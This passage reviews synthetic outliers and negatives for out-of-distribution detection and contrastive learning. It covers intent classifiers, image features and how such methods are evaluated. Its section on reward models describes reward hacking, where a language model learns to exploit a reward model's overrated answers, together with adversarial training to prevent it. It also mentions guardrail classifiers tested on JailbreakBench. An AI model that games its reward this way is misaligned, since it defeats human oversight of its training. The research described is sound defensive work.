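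The descriptions also matter. The model in *Agentic Clustering* marked "sorry i missed that" as out of scope because it misread the phrase as an apology, when the user wanted the assistant to repeat itself. Some of the model's apparent errors were labeling errors in CLINC150, where five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled as requests to change a PIN.

The choice of loss can reduce the harm from the remaining mislabelled outliers. With the uniform loss, the generated outliers reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 71.3% on TREC-10, a question dataset with only 2,800 training examples. Xu and colleagues instead penalise an outlier only if its top probability is higher than that of an ID example. An outlier at 60% adds no loss when compared with an ID example at 90%, so a known sentence mislabelled as an outlier can keep a fairly confident prediction. With this loss, accuracy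 hardly changed. When the outliers were real examples of the removed classes, however, the uniform loss gave better detection, with an average AUROC of 96.7% against 88.0%. The softer loss is therefore mainly useful when the outliers are noisy.

### Outliers for reward models

The strongest recent experiment with generated outliers concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers as a substitute for human judgement. During reinforcement learning, the language model learns to write answers with high scores. It may discover bad answers that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for such answers in advance:

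1. Train a language model to write answers that score highly with the target reward model but poorly with a second one.
2. Keep an answer if its target score is above average for that prompt and the two reward models disagree unusually strongly, by more than 1.96 standard deviations above the normal level.
3. Pair each kept answer with an ordinary, above-average answer, and label the ordinary one as better.
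4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data and retrain the reward model.
5. Repeat the whole procedure once.

In a simulation where a stronger reward model provided the true scores, the filter in step 2 raised the share of answers that were both overrated and truly bad from 73% to 93%. Disagreement is a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is strong. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 among the adversarial answers and −0.05 among ordinary ones.

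With the retrained reward model, the language model kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with a conventional one. Training was also more stable than with a method whose outliers are random answers to other prompts, which are much easier. This comparison is more informative than one with no outliers at all. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose slightly from 83.29% to 83.99%.

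Using more than about 1,000 outliers made the results worse, perhaps because the generated answers were too similar. The method can't find a bad answer that both reward models overrate. Language models judged the final answers, and they may have missed some of the same faults as the reward models.

Abbas and colleagues tried a simpler use of outliers for reward models. They added a detector to a reward model that judges chat well but maths and code poorly, so that users can ignore its scores on those subjects. The detector was 94.8% accurate with generated outliers and 95.2% with real ones. The reward model stayed fixed, so its scores didn't change.

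### Learning the generator's style

If people wrote all the known examples and a language model wrote all the outliers, a classifier can tell the two apart by style alone. *Under the Surface* (2024) found that machine-written text tends to be more formal and varies less in structure between domains. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found that classifiers trained to recognise such text are sensitive to sentence length and adverb use, and overfit to punctuation and spaces. A banking assistant that learned these cues would accept an unfamiliar request typed by a customer, and might reject a lost-card report that a customer had edited with a chatbot.

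The control is to test both kinds of request from both kinds of writer.

| Test request | Detector relies on content | Detector relies on style |
|---|---|---|
| Known intent, written by a person | Accepts | Accepts |
| Known intent, written by the generator | Accepts | Rejects |
| Unknown intent, written by a person | Rejects | Accepts |
| Unknown intent, written by the generator | Rejects | Rejects |

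The two detectors give different answers in the middle two rows, but a test on held-out generated outliers covers only the first and last rows, where their answers are the same.

Abbas and colleagues' results provide part of this control. The detector rejected about 90% of the film reviews, which people wrote, so it can't have relied on machine style alone. But a machine wrote the texts about minorities, so style could have helped the detector with those. They also didn't test the detector on machine-written versions of the news comments, a test that would show whether it rejects known content because of its style.

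Another option is to have the same model write both classes. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, did this for a safety classifier that detects requests outside a chatbot's purpose. GPT-4o wrote both the on-topic and the off-topic requests, so the classifier couldn't use its general style to tell them apart. The better of their two classifiers on this data had an F1 score of 99%, and results were similar on text from other language models. Its AUROC fell from 99% to 80% on JailbreakBench, a separate set of harmful and harmless requests, while their other classifier reached 92%. Style may not explain the drop, because they paired these requests with random chatbot descriptions, which probably made many of the harmless ones off-topic too.

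*Fence* (2026), which also trains small safety classifiers, tries to make the generated text more realistic. It repeatedly adjusts the generator's prompt while a second model tries to distinguish the output from real examples. The method needs some real text to start with, and generated text that closely matches the style of real text can still be mislabeled.

Intent classifiers can be trained with outliers without generating any text. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a language model receives a request and a short list of possible intents, and picks one or answers "out of scope". The training outliers are real requests whose correct intent is missing from the list. For example, "I want to change my PIN" is out of scope if the list contains only "lost card" and "check balance". The same sentence also appears in training with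 its correct intent, so the model can't tell from its style whether it is out of scope. But these outliers contain no new topics, so the model has to generalise from missing intents to requests that no intent covers.

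## Synthetic negatives in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning uses generated examples mainly to improve a network's features, and it usually works without class labels. The network receives two altered copies of the same photograph, for instance with different crops and colours. One copy is the anchor, the other is its positive, and other photographs serve as negatives. Training moves the anchor's feature vector towards the positive's and away from the negatives'. To match copies that differ in colour and framing, the network has to encode what the photograph shows.

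A negative is therefore another example. If the anchor is a car, a negative can be a horse or even a different car, and the horse will also serve as an anchor. An outlier lies outside all the classes, whatever the anchor is. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found that this difference affects *CSI*, their method for detecting unfamiliar images, which performed worse when they used collected outliers as negatives. They explain that the contrastive loss also makes the network distinguish the outliers from one another, which detection doesn't require.

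### The InfoNCE loss

The usual contrastive loss is InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_N/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the anchor and its positive, s₁ to s_N are its similarities to the N negatives, and τ is the temperature. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The formula is the cross-entropy of a classifier that has to pick the positive out of N + 1 candidates.

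Suppose the temperature is 0.1, the positive has a similarity of 0.9, and 100 negatives each have a similarity of 0.1. The positive contributes exp(9), about 8,103, and the negatives together contribute 100 × exp(1), about 272. The loss is log(1 + 272/8,103), or about 0.033. One more negative with a similarity of 0.8 adds exp(8), about 2,981, and raises the loss to about 0.337. About 1,100 extra negatives with a similarity of 0.1 would have the same effect.

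The gradient is just as uneven, because each negative pushes the anchor away with a strength proportional to its softmax probability. That probability is 26% for the negative with similarity 0.8 and 2.4% for the other 100 combined. Negatives that are very similar to the anchor are called hard negatives, and a higher temperature reduces their influence. At a temperature of 0.2, the hard negative would count as much as 33 easy ones.

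Kalantidis, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2020), in *Hard Negative Mixing for Contrastive Learning*, measured the probabilities of negatives during training in MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps the feature vectors of recent images in a queue and uses them as negatives. With a queue of about 16,000, the probabilities were fairly even at first, but as training went on, fewer and fewer negatives contributed noticeably to the loss. A longer queue therefore brings diminishing returns, because most of the additional negatives are easy.

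### Mixing the hardest negatives

Kalantidis and colleagues generate more hard negatives from those already in the queue. Their method, MoCHi, does the following for each anchor:

1. Rank the queue by similarity to the anchor and keep the hardest negatives, for example the top 1,024.
2. Pick two of them at random and take a weighted average with random weights.
3. Make some even harder negatives by averaging the anchor itself with one of the hardest negatives, giving the anchor a weight below one half.
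4. Scale the results to length one and add them to the negatives in the loss.

For example, a negative's similarity to the anchor rises from 0.5 to 0.69 when the anchor has a weight of 25%, and to almost 0.87 as the weight approaches 50%. The calculation uses only stored vectors, so it adds about as much computation as making the queue slightly longer.

A linear probe is a common test of features that involves freezing the network and training a linear classifier on its features with labels. The classifier's accuracy shows how well flat boundaries can separate the classes. Transfer tests instead use the trained network as the starting point for another task. The table includes both kinds of test, with object detection as the transfer task. The ImageNet-1K and detection rows all use the same MoCHi settings.

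| Test | Training epochs | MoCo-v2 | MoCHi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ImageNet-100 | 200 | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Linear probe, ImageNet-1K | 100 | 63.6% | 63.4% |
| Linear probe, ImageNet-1K | 200 | 67.9% | 66.9% |
| Linear probe, ImageNet-1K | 800 | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| Detection, PASCAL VOC (average precision) | 100 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| Detection, PASCAL VOC (average precision) | 200 | 56.8 | 57.5 |
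| Detection, PASCAL VOC (average precision) | 800 | 56.8 | 57.3 |

When trained on the full ImageNet, MoCHi improved object detection but not linear-probe accuracy. Other settings scored between 67.0% and 68.0% on the probe after 200 epochs, and none clearly beat MoCo-v2. Kalantidis and colleagues suspect that hard negatives bias the features when the probe uses the same dataset as the contrastive training. Mixing spreads the features more evenly over the sphere, but it also moves images of the same class further apart.

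### Six ways to make a hard negative

*SynCo* (Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2024) added four rules to the two in MoCHi. The table shows how each rule changes a negative n that has a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor q in a 256-dimensional space. The second negative, n′, has a similarity of 0.5 to both q and n.

| Rule | Formula before scaling | New similarity to the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Mix with the anchor | aq + (1 − a)n, a below 0.5 | 0.50 to 0.87 |
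| Extrapolate | n + b(n − q), b from 1 to 1.5 | 0 to −0.11 |
| Mix two negatives | cn + (1 − c)n′ | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Add noise | n + Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01) | about 0.49 |
| Follow the gradient | n + 0.01q | 0.51 |
| Follow the gradient's sign | n + 0.01 sign(q) | about 0.58 |

Only mixing with the anchor can make a negative much harder. Extrapolation moves the negative away from the anchor, which makes it easier. The noise and gradient rules produce near-copies of the original hard negative, which has about the same effect as counting it twice.

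Yet the six rules gave similar results in a linear probe on ImageNet-100. Accuracy was 47.7% without synthetic negatives, between 48.0% and 48.2% with any single rule, and 48.4% with all six. Greater hardness can't explain why extrapolation helped as much as mixing with the anchor. Differences this small could also be due to chance. Some pairs of rules did worse than no synthetic negatives, with accuracies as low as 46.3%.

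On the full ImageNet, SynCo reached 67.9% after 200 epochs, compared with a published 67.5% for MoCo-v2. But Kalantidis and colleagues got 67.9% from MoCo-v2 in an earlier run of their own. After 800 epochs, SynCo reached 70.7% and MoCo-v2 71.1%. SynCo reached 71.6% in a single run in which Giakoumoglou and Stathaki stopped generating synthetic negatives at epoch 400. They suggest that the task had become too hard for the network to keep learning from it.

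They also write that MoCHi falls 2.4 points behind MoCo-v2 after 800 epochs, using the published MoCo-v2 score of 71.1%. When Kalantidis and colleagues ran both methods with the same setup, the gap was 0.3 points.

SynCo's gains were clearer in other tests. When a classifier was trained with only 1% of the ImageNet labels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 50.8%. Average precision for detection on MS-COCO rose from 38.9 to 39.9.

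The benefit also depends on queue length. On ImageNet-100, synthetic negatives raised accuracy from 47.7% to 48.4% with a queue of about 65,000, but lowered it from 50.1% to 48.3% with a queue of about 4,000. The best result in that comparison, 50.5%, came from MoCo-v2 with a queue of about 8,000 and no synthetic negatives, so choosing a better queue length would have helped more than generating negatives.

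### Vision transformers in 2025 and 2026

The experiments with MoCHi and SynCo used convolutional networks. More recent work applies the same idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. *Unsupervised Training of Vision Transformers with Synthetic Negatives* (2025) adds synthetic vectors to the queue in the same way. *Fake & Square* (2025) combines such vectors with a generated copy of ImageNet-100, so both the training images and some of the negatives are synthetic.

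The most extensive results come from *ViTAMINS*, by Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2026). They added the six SynCo rules to MoBY, a contrastive method for transformers, and trained four networks on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They evaluated the networks with a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the ten training images with the most similar features. The table shows results for the two smaller networks, for which they also ran MoBY themselves.

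| Network | Test | MoBY, their own run | With synthetic negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Linear probe | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| ViT-S | Nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 71.0% |
| Swin-T | Linear probe | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| Swin-T | Nearest neighbours | 67.8% | 69.3% |

The gains shrink to 0.3 and 0.4 points when measured against MoBY's published linear-probe scores of 72.8% and 75.0%. The nearest-neighbour gain is much larger for ViT-S, which suggests that images of the same class lie closer together even though a linear classifier benefits little. The gain of up to 11.3 points reported in the abstract comes from comparing Swin-T with BYOL, a method that uses no negatives.

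The timing of the synthetic negatives seems to be essential. Giakoumoglou and colleagues generate none at the start of training, when the features are still disorganised, or in the last 100 epochs. When they kept generating them until the end, the linear probe reached only 72.2% for ViT-S and 74.1% for Swin-T, no better than MoBY. When they stopped for the last 100 epochs, the method worked with a queue of only 4,096, a size at which synthetic negatives had made SynCo worse.

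Transfer results were mostly positive. A linear probe on CIFAR-100 improved from 73.0% to 79.7% for ViT-S and from 76.5% to 77.7% for Swin-T. On a dataset of flower species, however, Swin-T fell from 90.3% to 89.5%.

### Destroying the structure of an image

A negative can also be an altered image. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) cut a photograph into quarters and shuffle them. The result has almost the same colours and textures as the original, but its parts are in the wrong places. The network can separate the two only by learning how the parts fit together. Other versions join halves of two photographs, blend two photographs, or replace a patch with its average colour or with a patch from another image.

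Sinha and colleagues intend these images to be outliers that lie outside the training data. The network processes them like any other image, and the InfoNCE loss includes them among the negatives. In linear probes with MoCo-v2, the best alteration raised accuracy from 91.20% to 92.26% on CIFAR-10, from 69.63% to 70.17% on CIFAR-100 and from 69.41% to 70.01% on ImageNet-100. A different alteration was best on each dataset, and joining two halves slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. Transfer to detection on PASCAL VOC improved average precision by only 0.25 points.

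Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, make negatives from the anchor's own photograph in two ways:

- Texture negatives: take one patch from the centre and one from a random place, then let a texture-synthesis program fill a whole image with similar patterns.
- Patch negatives: cut many patches from random places and tile them into a new image, with a patch size between 16 and 72 pixels.

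A photo of a dog becomes an image of fur and grass with no recognisable dog. These negatives are much harder than ordinary ones. In a trained MoCo-v2 network, the average similarity to the anchor was 0.94 for positives, almost exactly zero for other photos, 0.30 for patch negatives and 0.35 for texture negatives.

The loss multiplies the similarity of such a negative by a factor α, and a larger α penalises reliance on texture more strongly. Ge and colleagues tested the features on ordinary photographs and on altered versions of the same classes. They call the altered versions out-of-distribution, but the network should recognise them rather than reject them. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for networks trained on ImageNet-100, averaged over three runs.

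| Test images | MoCo-v2 | Patch negatives, α = 2 | Patch negatives, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 77.88% | 79.35% | 75.58% |
| Corrupted photographs | 43.08% | 45.13% | 44.45% |
| Sketches | 28.24% | 31.76% | 34.03% |
| Art and other renditions | 32.92% | 34.78% | 36.89% |

With α = 2, accuracy improved everywhere. With α = 3, the network improved further on sketches, which have little texture, but got worse on photographs, partly because texture helps to distinguish similar classes. Accuracy at naming dog breeds fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy at recognising that an image shows a dog hardly changed. Texture negatives helped less than patch negatives, perhaps because each photograph had only one fixed texture image.

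Patch negatives can also stop the network from using colour as a shortcut. Contrastive methods normally change the colours of the two copies of an image at random, since otherwise the network can match them by colour alone. A patch negative has nearly the same colours as the anchor, so colour no longer identifies the positive. When Ge and colleagues left out the random colour changes, patch negatives raised accuracy from 70.44% to 76.42%.

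On the full ImageNet, accuracy on sketches was 17.47% for MoCo-v2, 18.58% with patch negatives and 16.32% with MoCHi, while accuracy on photographs was nearly the same for all three. These are single runs, but they suggest that mixing existing features doesn't reduce reliance on texture, whereas synthetic images used as negatives can target it directly.

### Rotated copies for novelty detection

CSI, one of the stronger competitors of VOS on road scenes, uses negatives for out-of-distribution detection. Tack and colleagues rotate every training image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treat each rotated version as a separate image. Two differently cropped copies of an upright car are positives for each other, but an upside-down copy of the same car is a negative. The network also learns to predict the rotation.

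At test time, CSI finds the training image whose features are most similar to the new image's and multiplies that similarity by the length of the new image's feature vector. It does this for all four rotations and combines the results with the rotation classifier's output into one score. A high score means the image resembles the training images.

Tack and colleagues tested CSI on CIFAR-10 with one class as normal and the others as anomalies. Average AUROC was 87.9% for ordinary contrastive learning, 91.6% with rotated negatives, and 94.3% when they also added the rotation classifier. The final network reached 91.3% with the simple similarity score, so roughly half of the total gain came from better features and the rest from the more elaborate score.

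Treating the same rotated copies as positives reduced AUROC to 76.5%. Training this way would teach the network to ignore orientation, a useful cue to what a normal photograph looks like.

Without class labels in training, CSI improved detection but not classification. A linear probe on CIFAR-10 reached 90.19% accuracy with CSI and 90.48% with ordinary contrastive learning. With class labels, CSI raised classification accuracy from 93.8% to 94.8%. It also raised AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 88.6% to 90.5%, but lowered it for house numbers from 97.3% to 96.5%.

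Rotation doesn't suit every dataset. To choose an alteration, Tack and colleagues first train an ordinary contrastive network and measure how well it distinguishes altered training images from the originals. On CIFAR-10, rotation was the easiest alteration to detect and worked best as a source of negatives. A rotated texture still looks like an ordinary texture, so using rotations as negatives made outlier detection worse on a texture dataset. Adding noise worked better there.

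### Negatives that share the anchor's class

The main objection to synthetic negatives is that some of them may show the same kind of object as the anchor. Ordinary contrastive learning already has these false negatives, because without labels it cannot exclude other cars when the anchor is a car. With 100 equally common classes, about 160 of 16,000 negatives share the anchor's class. Selecting the hardest negatives makes the problem worse, because good features place images of the same class close together.

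Kalantidis and colleagues measured how much false negatives reduce accuracy by using the labels to remove them all. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 78.0% to 81.8% for MoCo-v2 and from 79.0% to 82.5% for MoCHi. These gains of almost four points are much larger than the one point or so that mixing adds. Around 8% of the vectors that MoCHi made from two negatives had at least one component from the anchor's class, and around 1% had two.

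Mixing with the anchor also risks producing a negative that belongs to the anchor's own class. At a similarity of 0.87, a synthetic negative is almost as close to the anchor as a typical positive, and nothing confirms that it represents another class. MoCHi limits this risk by keeping the anchor's weight below one half. MoCHi improved accuracy on ImageNet-100 despite the remaining risk, because a linear classifier only needs the classes to be separable, not tightly packed. A mislabelled outlier can do more damage, since it directly trains a classifier to be less confident on a known class.

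Labels solve the problem where they exist. The labelled version of CSI treats all images with the same class and rotation as positives. Without labels, a statistical correction is possible. Chuang and colleagues proposed a debiased loss, which estimates what the average negative would contribute if none shared the anchor's class. If a share π of random examples does, then:

average over true negatives = (average over all examples − π × average over positives) / (1 − π)

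If π is 1% and the average exponential in the loss is 100 for all examples and 8,103 for positives, the corrected average is about 19. False negatives therefore contributed roughly four fifths of the original average. The method needs a guess for π, and a wrong guess can remove too much or too little.

On STL-10, a dataset of ten object classes, Ge and colleagues list an accuracy of 80.16% for SimCLR, another contrastive method. They list 84.90% with the debiased loss and 87.42% with a related loss that gives more weight to hard negatives, both read from a published graph. MoCo-v2 with well-chosen settings reached 88.00% without any correction and 89.36% with patch negatives. Better settings may therefore provide some of the same improvement as the corrections.

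Making the negative from the anchor's own image avoids accidentally picking another image of the same class, but only if the alteration removes the class. Mirroring a car still leaves a car in the image. When Sinha and colleagues used mirrored images as negatives for a GAN, its FID (an image-quality error, where lower is better) rose from 18.64 to 124.32, whereas negatives made by shuffling each image's quarters reduced it to 12.61. Texture negatives fail in a similar way for classes that people and networks recognise by their surface. Ge and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet classifier could identify some classes, such as dishrags, from the texture images alone, so a texture negative made from a dishrag still shows a dishrag.

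## Testing the trained model and recognising failures

A low loss on synthetic outliers doesn't show whether a network will detect anything else, so the trained network needs a test on real unfamiliar inputs. That test can still mislead if, for example, the improvement from training with synthetic outliers is smaller than the variation between training runs, or disappears on a different set of unfamiliar inputs.

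### Repeated runs and baselines without outliers

*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares HamOS with other methods, using a pretrained ResNet-34 for each. Li and Zhang fine-tuned the network for 20 epochs with each training method and left it unchanged for the post-hoc methods. The table gives averages over five far-OOD test sets (handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and two sets of scenes), with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign. CIDER uses the same contrastive loss as HamOS but no outliers.

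| Method | Synthetic outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 32.17 ± 6.38% | 59.78 ± 2.16% |
| Energy | No | 41.85 ± 13.78% | 60.86 ± 1.87% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | No | 22.86 ± 1.12% | 56.96 ± 2.96% |
| CIDER | No | 16.28 ± 0.68% | 49.64 ± 1.80% |
| VOS | Yes | 42.37 ± 21.13% | 58.55 ± 1.53% |
| NPOS | Yes | 14.39 ± 0.87% | 51.41 ± 1.88% |
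| HamOS | Yes | 10.48 ± 0.76% | 46.68 ± 1.44% |

The FPR95 of VOS on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 21 points across runs, so a single run could easily give 25% or 60%. Someone who trained it once might conclude that it nearly matches nearest-neighbour distance or is worse than every baseline. Even an average over three runs would have a standard error of about 12 points.

The outliers may not be the cause of this instability. The energy score also varied by almost 14 points on networks trained without outliers, while the methods based on distances in feature space varied by about one point. On CIFAR-100, VOS was as stable as the other methods.

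Du and colleagues reported a much better result for VOS on CIFAR-10, 24.87% against 42.37%, but they used a WideResNet and six test sets, and they introduced outliers during the main training instead of briefly fine-tuning a finished network. The energy baseline was also lower in their experiment, so it is safer to compare methods within each experiment. VOS improved on the energy score by about eight points in the original work and was half a point worse than it in the rerun.

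How much a method appears to improve detection also depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, NPOS improves on maximum softmax probability by almost 18 points, but nearest-neighbour distance achieves more than half of that gain without retraining. Compared with CIDER, NPOS gains only 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and does 1.8 points worse on CIFAR-100. HamOS beats CIDER by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on CIFAR-100, so its outliers probably help.

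Li and Zhang report that HamOS improves on the best other method by 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100. These are relative reductions. On CIFAR-10, the drop is from 14.39% to 10.48%, or 3.9 percentage points. A relative figure can make a small change look large when errors are already rare, since a reduction from 2% to 1% would count as 50%.

The rerun may also underestimate some of the competitors. Li and Zhang used the settings recommended in the NPOS and PALM papers, but those settings may not suit 20 epochs of fine-tuning. PALM is a later development of CIDER, yet its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 32.25%, about twice CIDER's. CSI's classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.75%, 15 points below the network it started from. These results suggest that PALM and CSI did not train properly in the rerun.

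### Averages over several test sets

On ImageNet-1K, HamOS had the lowest average FPR95 of the eight training methods compared, at 44.59%. PALM followed with 45.62% and VOS with 45.96%. But HamOS was not the best on any of the four test sets.

| OOD images | Best method | Its FPR95 | HamOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | PALM | 25.33% | 25.65% |
| Scenes (SUN) | VOS | 48.11% | 51.08% |
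| Scenes (Places365) | CIDER | 57.92% | 59.80% |
| Textures | Contrastive training with nearest-neighbour distance | 36.57% | 41.84% |

HamOS has the best average because none of its results is very weak, which is useful when nobody knows what kind of input to expect. But its lead over PALM is only one point, and the ImageNet-1K results have no standard deviations. Adding or removing one test set could easily change the ranking.

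Changing the detection score made a much larger difference than changing the training method. Li and Zhang report an FPR95 of 25.55% for HamOS with Scale, a post-hoc method that rescales the network's activations before computing the energy. That is 19 points better than HamOS with nearest-neighbour distance, whereas all eight training methods lie within seven points of one another. But on the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, Scale was the worst post-hoc method, with an FPR95 of 63.18%. A fair comparison therefore needs several post-hoc scores, each applied to networks trained with and without outliers.

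### The size of the test

Repeated training runs cannot make up for a test with very few images. Karzanov and Detyniecki's dog test had roughly 20 OOD images, so the difference between an FPR95 of 5% for VOS and 0% for GCOS was one image.

Every FPR95 they measured in their CIFAR tests is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 OOD images per set. With that many images, an FPR95 near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points from the choice of images alone. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on Places365, they list 39.50% for VOS, 40.11% for energy without outliers and 41.50% for GCOS, differences too small for this test to distinguish the methods.

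All methods should also be tested on the same images. In the dog test, the post-hoc baselines appear to have been tested on a different set from the training methods. The FPR95 for maximum softmax probability is 96.96%, which matches 830 of the 856 OOD dogs in the dataset, while the figures for VOS and GCOS are consistent with a set of 20 images.

Two nearly identical scores also gave very different results. On dogs, the AUROC is 88.35% for energy without outliers and 58.42% for the largest logit. Energy is roughly minus the largest logit, so on the same network the two should rank images in almost the same order. The 30-point gap suggests that the networks differed as well as the images. GCOS's large lead over post-hoc methods in this comparison is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

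Standard deviations can help to spot inconsistencies between a main result and its repetitions. On MVTec, the main AUROC for GCOS was about three points below the mean over five random seeds, which is more than ten times the standard deviation of 0.29 points. For retina images, the main result was almost five standard deviations above the mean. Random seeds can't explain such differences, so something else must have changed between the main test and the repetition.

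A very small standard deviation can also be a warning. Karzanov and Detyniecki report standard deviations below 0.01 over three independent training runs of GCOS for object detection on PASCAL VOC. Their AUROC for dogs and coloured digits varied by two to three points between seeds, and the FPR95 of VOS varied by up to 2.9 points on the same object detection task. Variation this small would be more typical of scoring one trained network three times.

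It helps to report both FPR95 and AUROC because they can rank methods differently. In the same experiment, GCOS had a better AUROC than VOS on OpenImages (86.57% against 85.23%) but a much worse FPR95 (60.69% against 51.33%). Its FPR95 was even worse than that of the energy score without outliers (58.69%).

### Near-OOD inputs

A model can score well on average on far-OOD images but still fail on images that resemble the known classes. Karzanov and Detyniecki tested CIFAR networks on LSUN scenes (far-OOD) and on the other CIFAR dataset (near-OOD). The table gives FPR95, and its first two columns of results use the logistic loss from VOS.

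| Known classes | OOD images | Gaussian outliers | GCOS outliers | Complete GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 6.5% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.0% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 21.5% | 17.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 83.5% | 89.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the three methods seem to detect scenes almost equally well, but they differ by more than 23 points on near-OOD images. When the known classes come from CIFAR-100, all three wrongly accept at least four fifths of CIFAR-10 images as known. This is particularly disappointing for GCOS, which is meant for near-OOD detection.

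Li and Zhang also used the near-OOD tests from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which use Tiny ImageNet as well as the other CIFAR dataset. HamOS beat all the other methods when the known classes came from CIFAR-10, but no method was consistently best with CIFAR-100. VOS had no advantage over maximum softmax probability in the near-OOD tests on ImageNet-200.

Training with outliers can make detection much worse. On MVTec's factory parts, FPR95 was 27.69% without outliers and 70.77% with VOS. The test probably had only 65 OOD images, but the increase corresponds to 28 more accepted defects, too many to attribute to the chance selection of images. A far-OOD test would not have revealed the problem, so evaluations should report near-OOD and far-OOD results separately.

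### Accuracy on the known classes

FPR95 and AUROC can improve while the classifier gets worse, because neither measures whether the network assigns an accepted image to the right class. On ImageNet-1K, Li and Zhang measured classification accuracies of 69.92% for NPOS, 76.10% for HamOS and 76.25% for VOS.

The outliers are probably not the main reason for NPOS's low accuracy, because CIDER uses no outliers and its accuracy was also low, at 73.12%. Both methods concentrate on arranging the classes in feature space. HamOS uses a similar contrastive loss, but it keeps the original classification layer and continues to train it with cross-entropy.

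Even a small loss of accuracy on known inputs can matter, because they are usually much more common than unfamiliar ones. The next table compares three options on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network with nearest-neighbour distance | 95.17% | 22.86% |
| NPOS | 93.95% | 14.39% |
| HamOS | 94.67% | 10.48% |

Compared with the original network, NPOS misclassifies 1.22 more of every 100 known images and detects 8.47 more of every 100 unfamiliar ones. If misclassifying a known image is as bad as missing an unfamiliar one, and a share p of all inputs is OOD, NPOS is better only when 8.47 × p > 1.22 × (1 − p), which means p must be above about 13%. For HamOS, the threshold is about 4%. These figures are rough because the detector may reject some of the images that the classifier gets wrong, but they show that a clear gain in FPR95 may not be worthwhile when unfamiliar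 inputs are rare.

The average can also hide damage to a single class. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images overall might accept 98.9% in nine classes and only 60% in the tenth. Synthetic outliers could plausibly cause this, because a sampler may place them too close to one class, such as one with an unusual shape or very few examples. Measuring accuracy and acceptance for each class is therefore worthwhile.

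The test set should also include altered images of the known classes, because outlier training can reduce accuracy on them, as training with collected outliers did. For example, testing a road-scene model on pictures of cars in fog or snow can show whether it has learned to reject any car that looks unusual.

### Angles between features

If the outliers improve the features, unfamiliar images should lie farther from the known classes in feature space. Li and Zhang measured this on CIFAR-10 with three average angles between unit-length feature vectors:

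- the angle between an OOD image and the nearest class prototype, where larger is better for detection
- the angle between the prototypes of different classes, where larger means that the classes are farther apart
- the angle between an ID image and the prototype of its own class, where smaller means that the classes are more compact

They computed average cosines and converted them to degrees. SSD+ in the table is a contrastive method that scores images by Mahalanobis distance.

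| Method | OOD image to nearest class | Between classes | ID image to own class | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | 20.6° | 53.7° | 15.9° | 18.49% |
| PALM | 53.1° | 93.7° | 40.9° | 32.25% |
| CIDER | 59.0° | 95.5° | 34.7° | 16.28% |
| NPOS | 70.5° | 90.6° | 31.9° | 14.39% |
| HamOS | 78.7° | 86.5° | 34.7° | 10.48% |

HamOS places unfamiliar images almost 20 degrees farther from the nearest class than CIDER does, while keeping the known classes about equally compact, which is what the outliers are meant to achieve.

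An angle of 78.7 degrees is also close to that of a random vector, which in 128 dimensions is on average about 82 degrees from the nearest of ten prototypes. The network thus places most unfamiliar images almost as if they had nothing in common with the known classes. House numbers are even farther away, at 92.2 degrees.

The known classes, however, move closer together, from 95.5 degrees apart with CIDER to 86.5 with HamOS. CIDER had almost reached the maximum possible. The sum of ten unit vectors cannot have a negative squared length, so the average cosine between different vectors is at least −1/9, which corresponds to 96.4 degrees. The separation may be smaller with HamOS because its outlier loss favours an arrangement that leaves more room for unfamiliar images.

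Moving the classes closer together didn't harm classification. HamOS reached 94.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and CIDER reached 93.98%. SSD+ had far smaller angles between classes than CIDER, yet its accuracy was almost the same, at 93.95%. As Li and Zhang point out, neither the distance between classes nor their compactness directly measures how well a network separates ID from OOD images.

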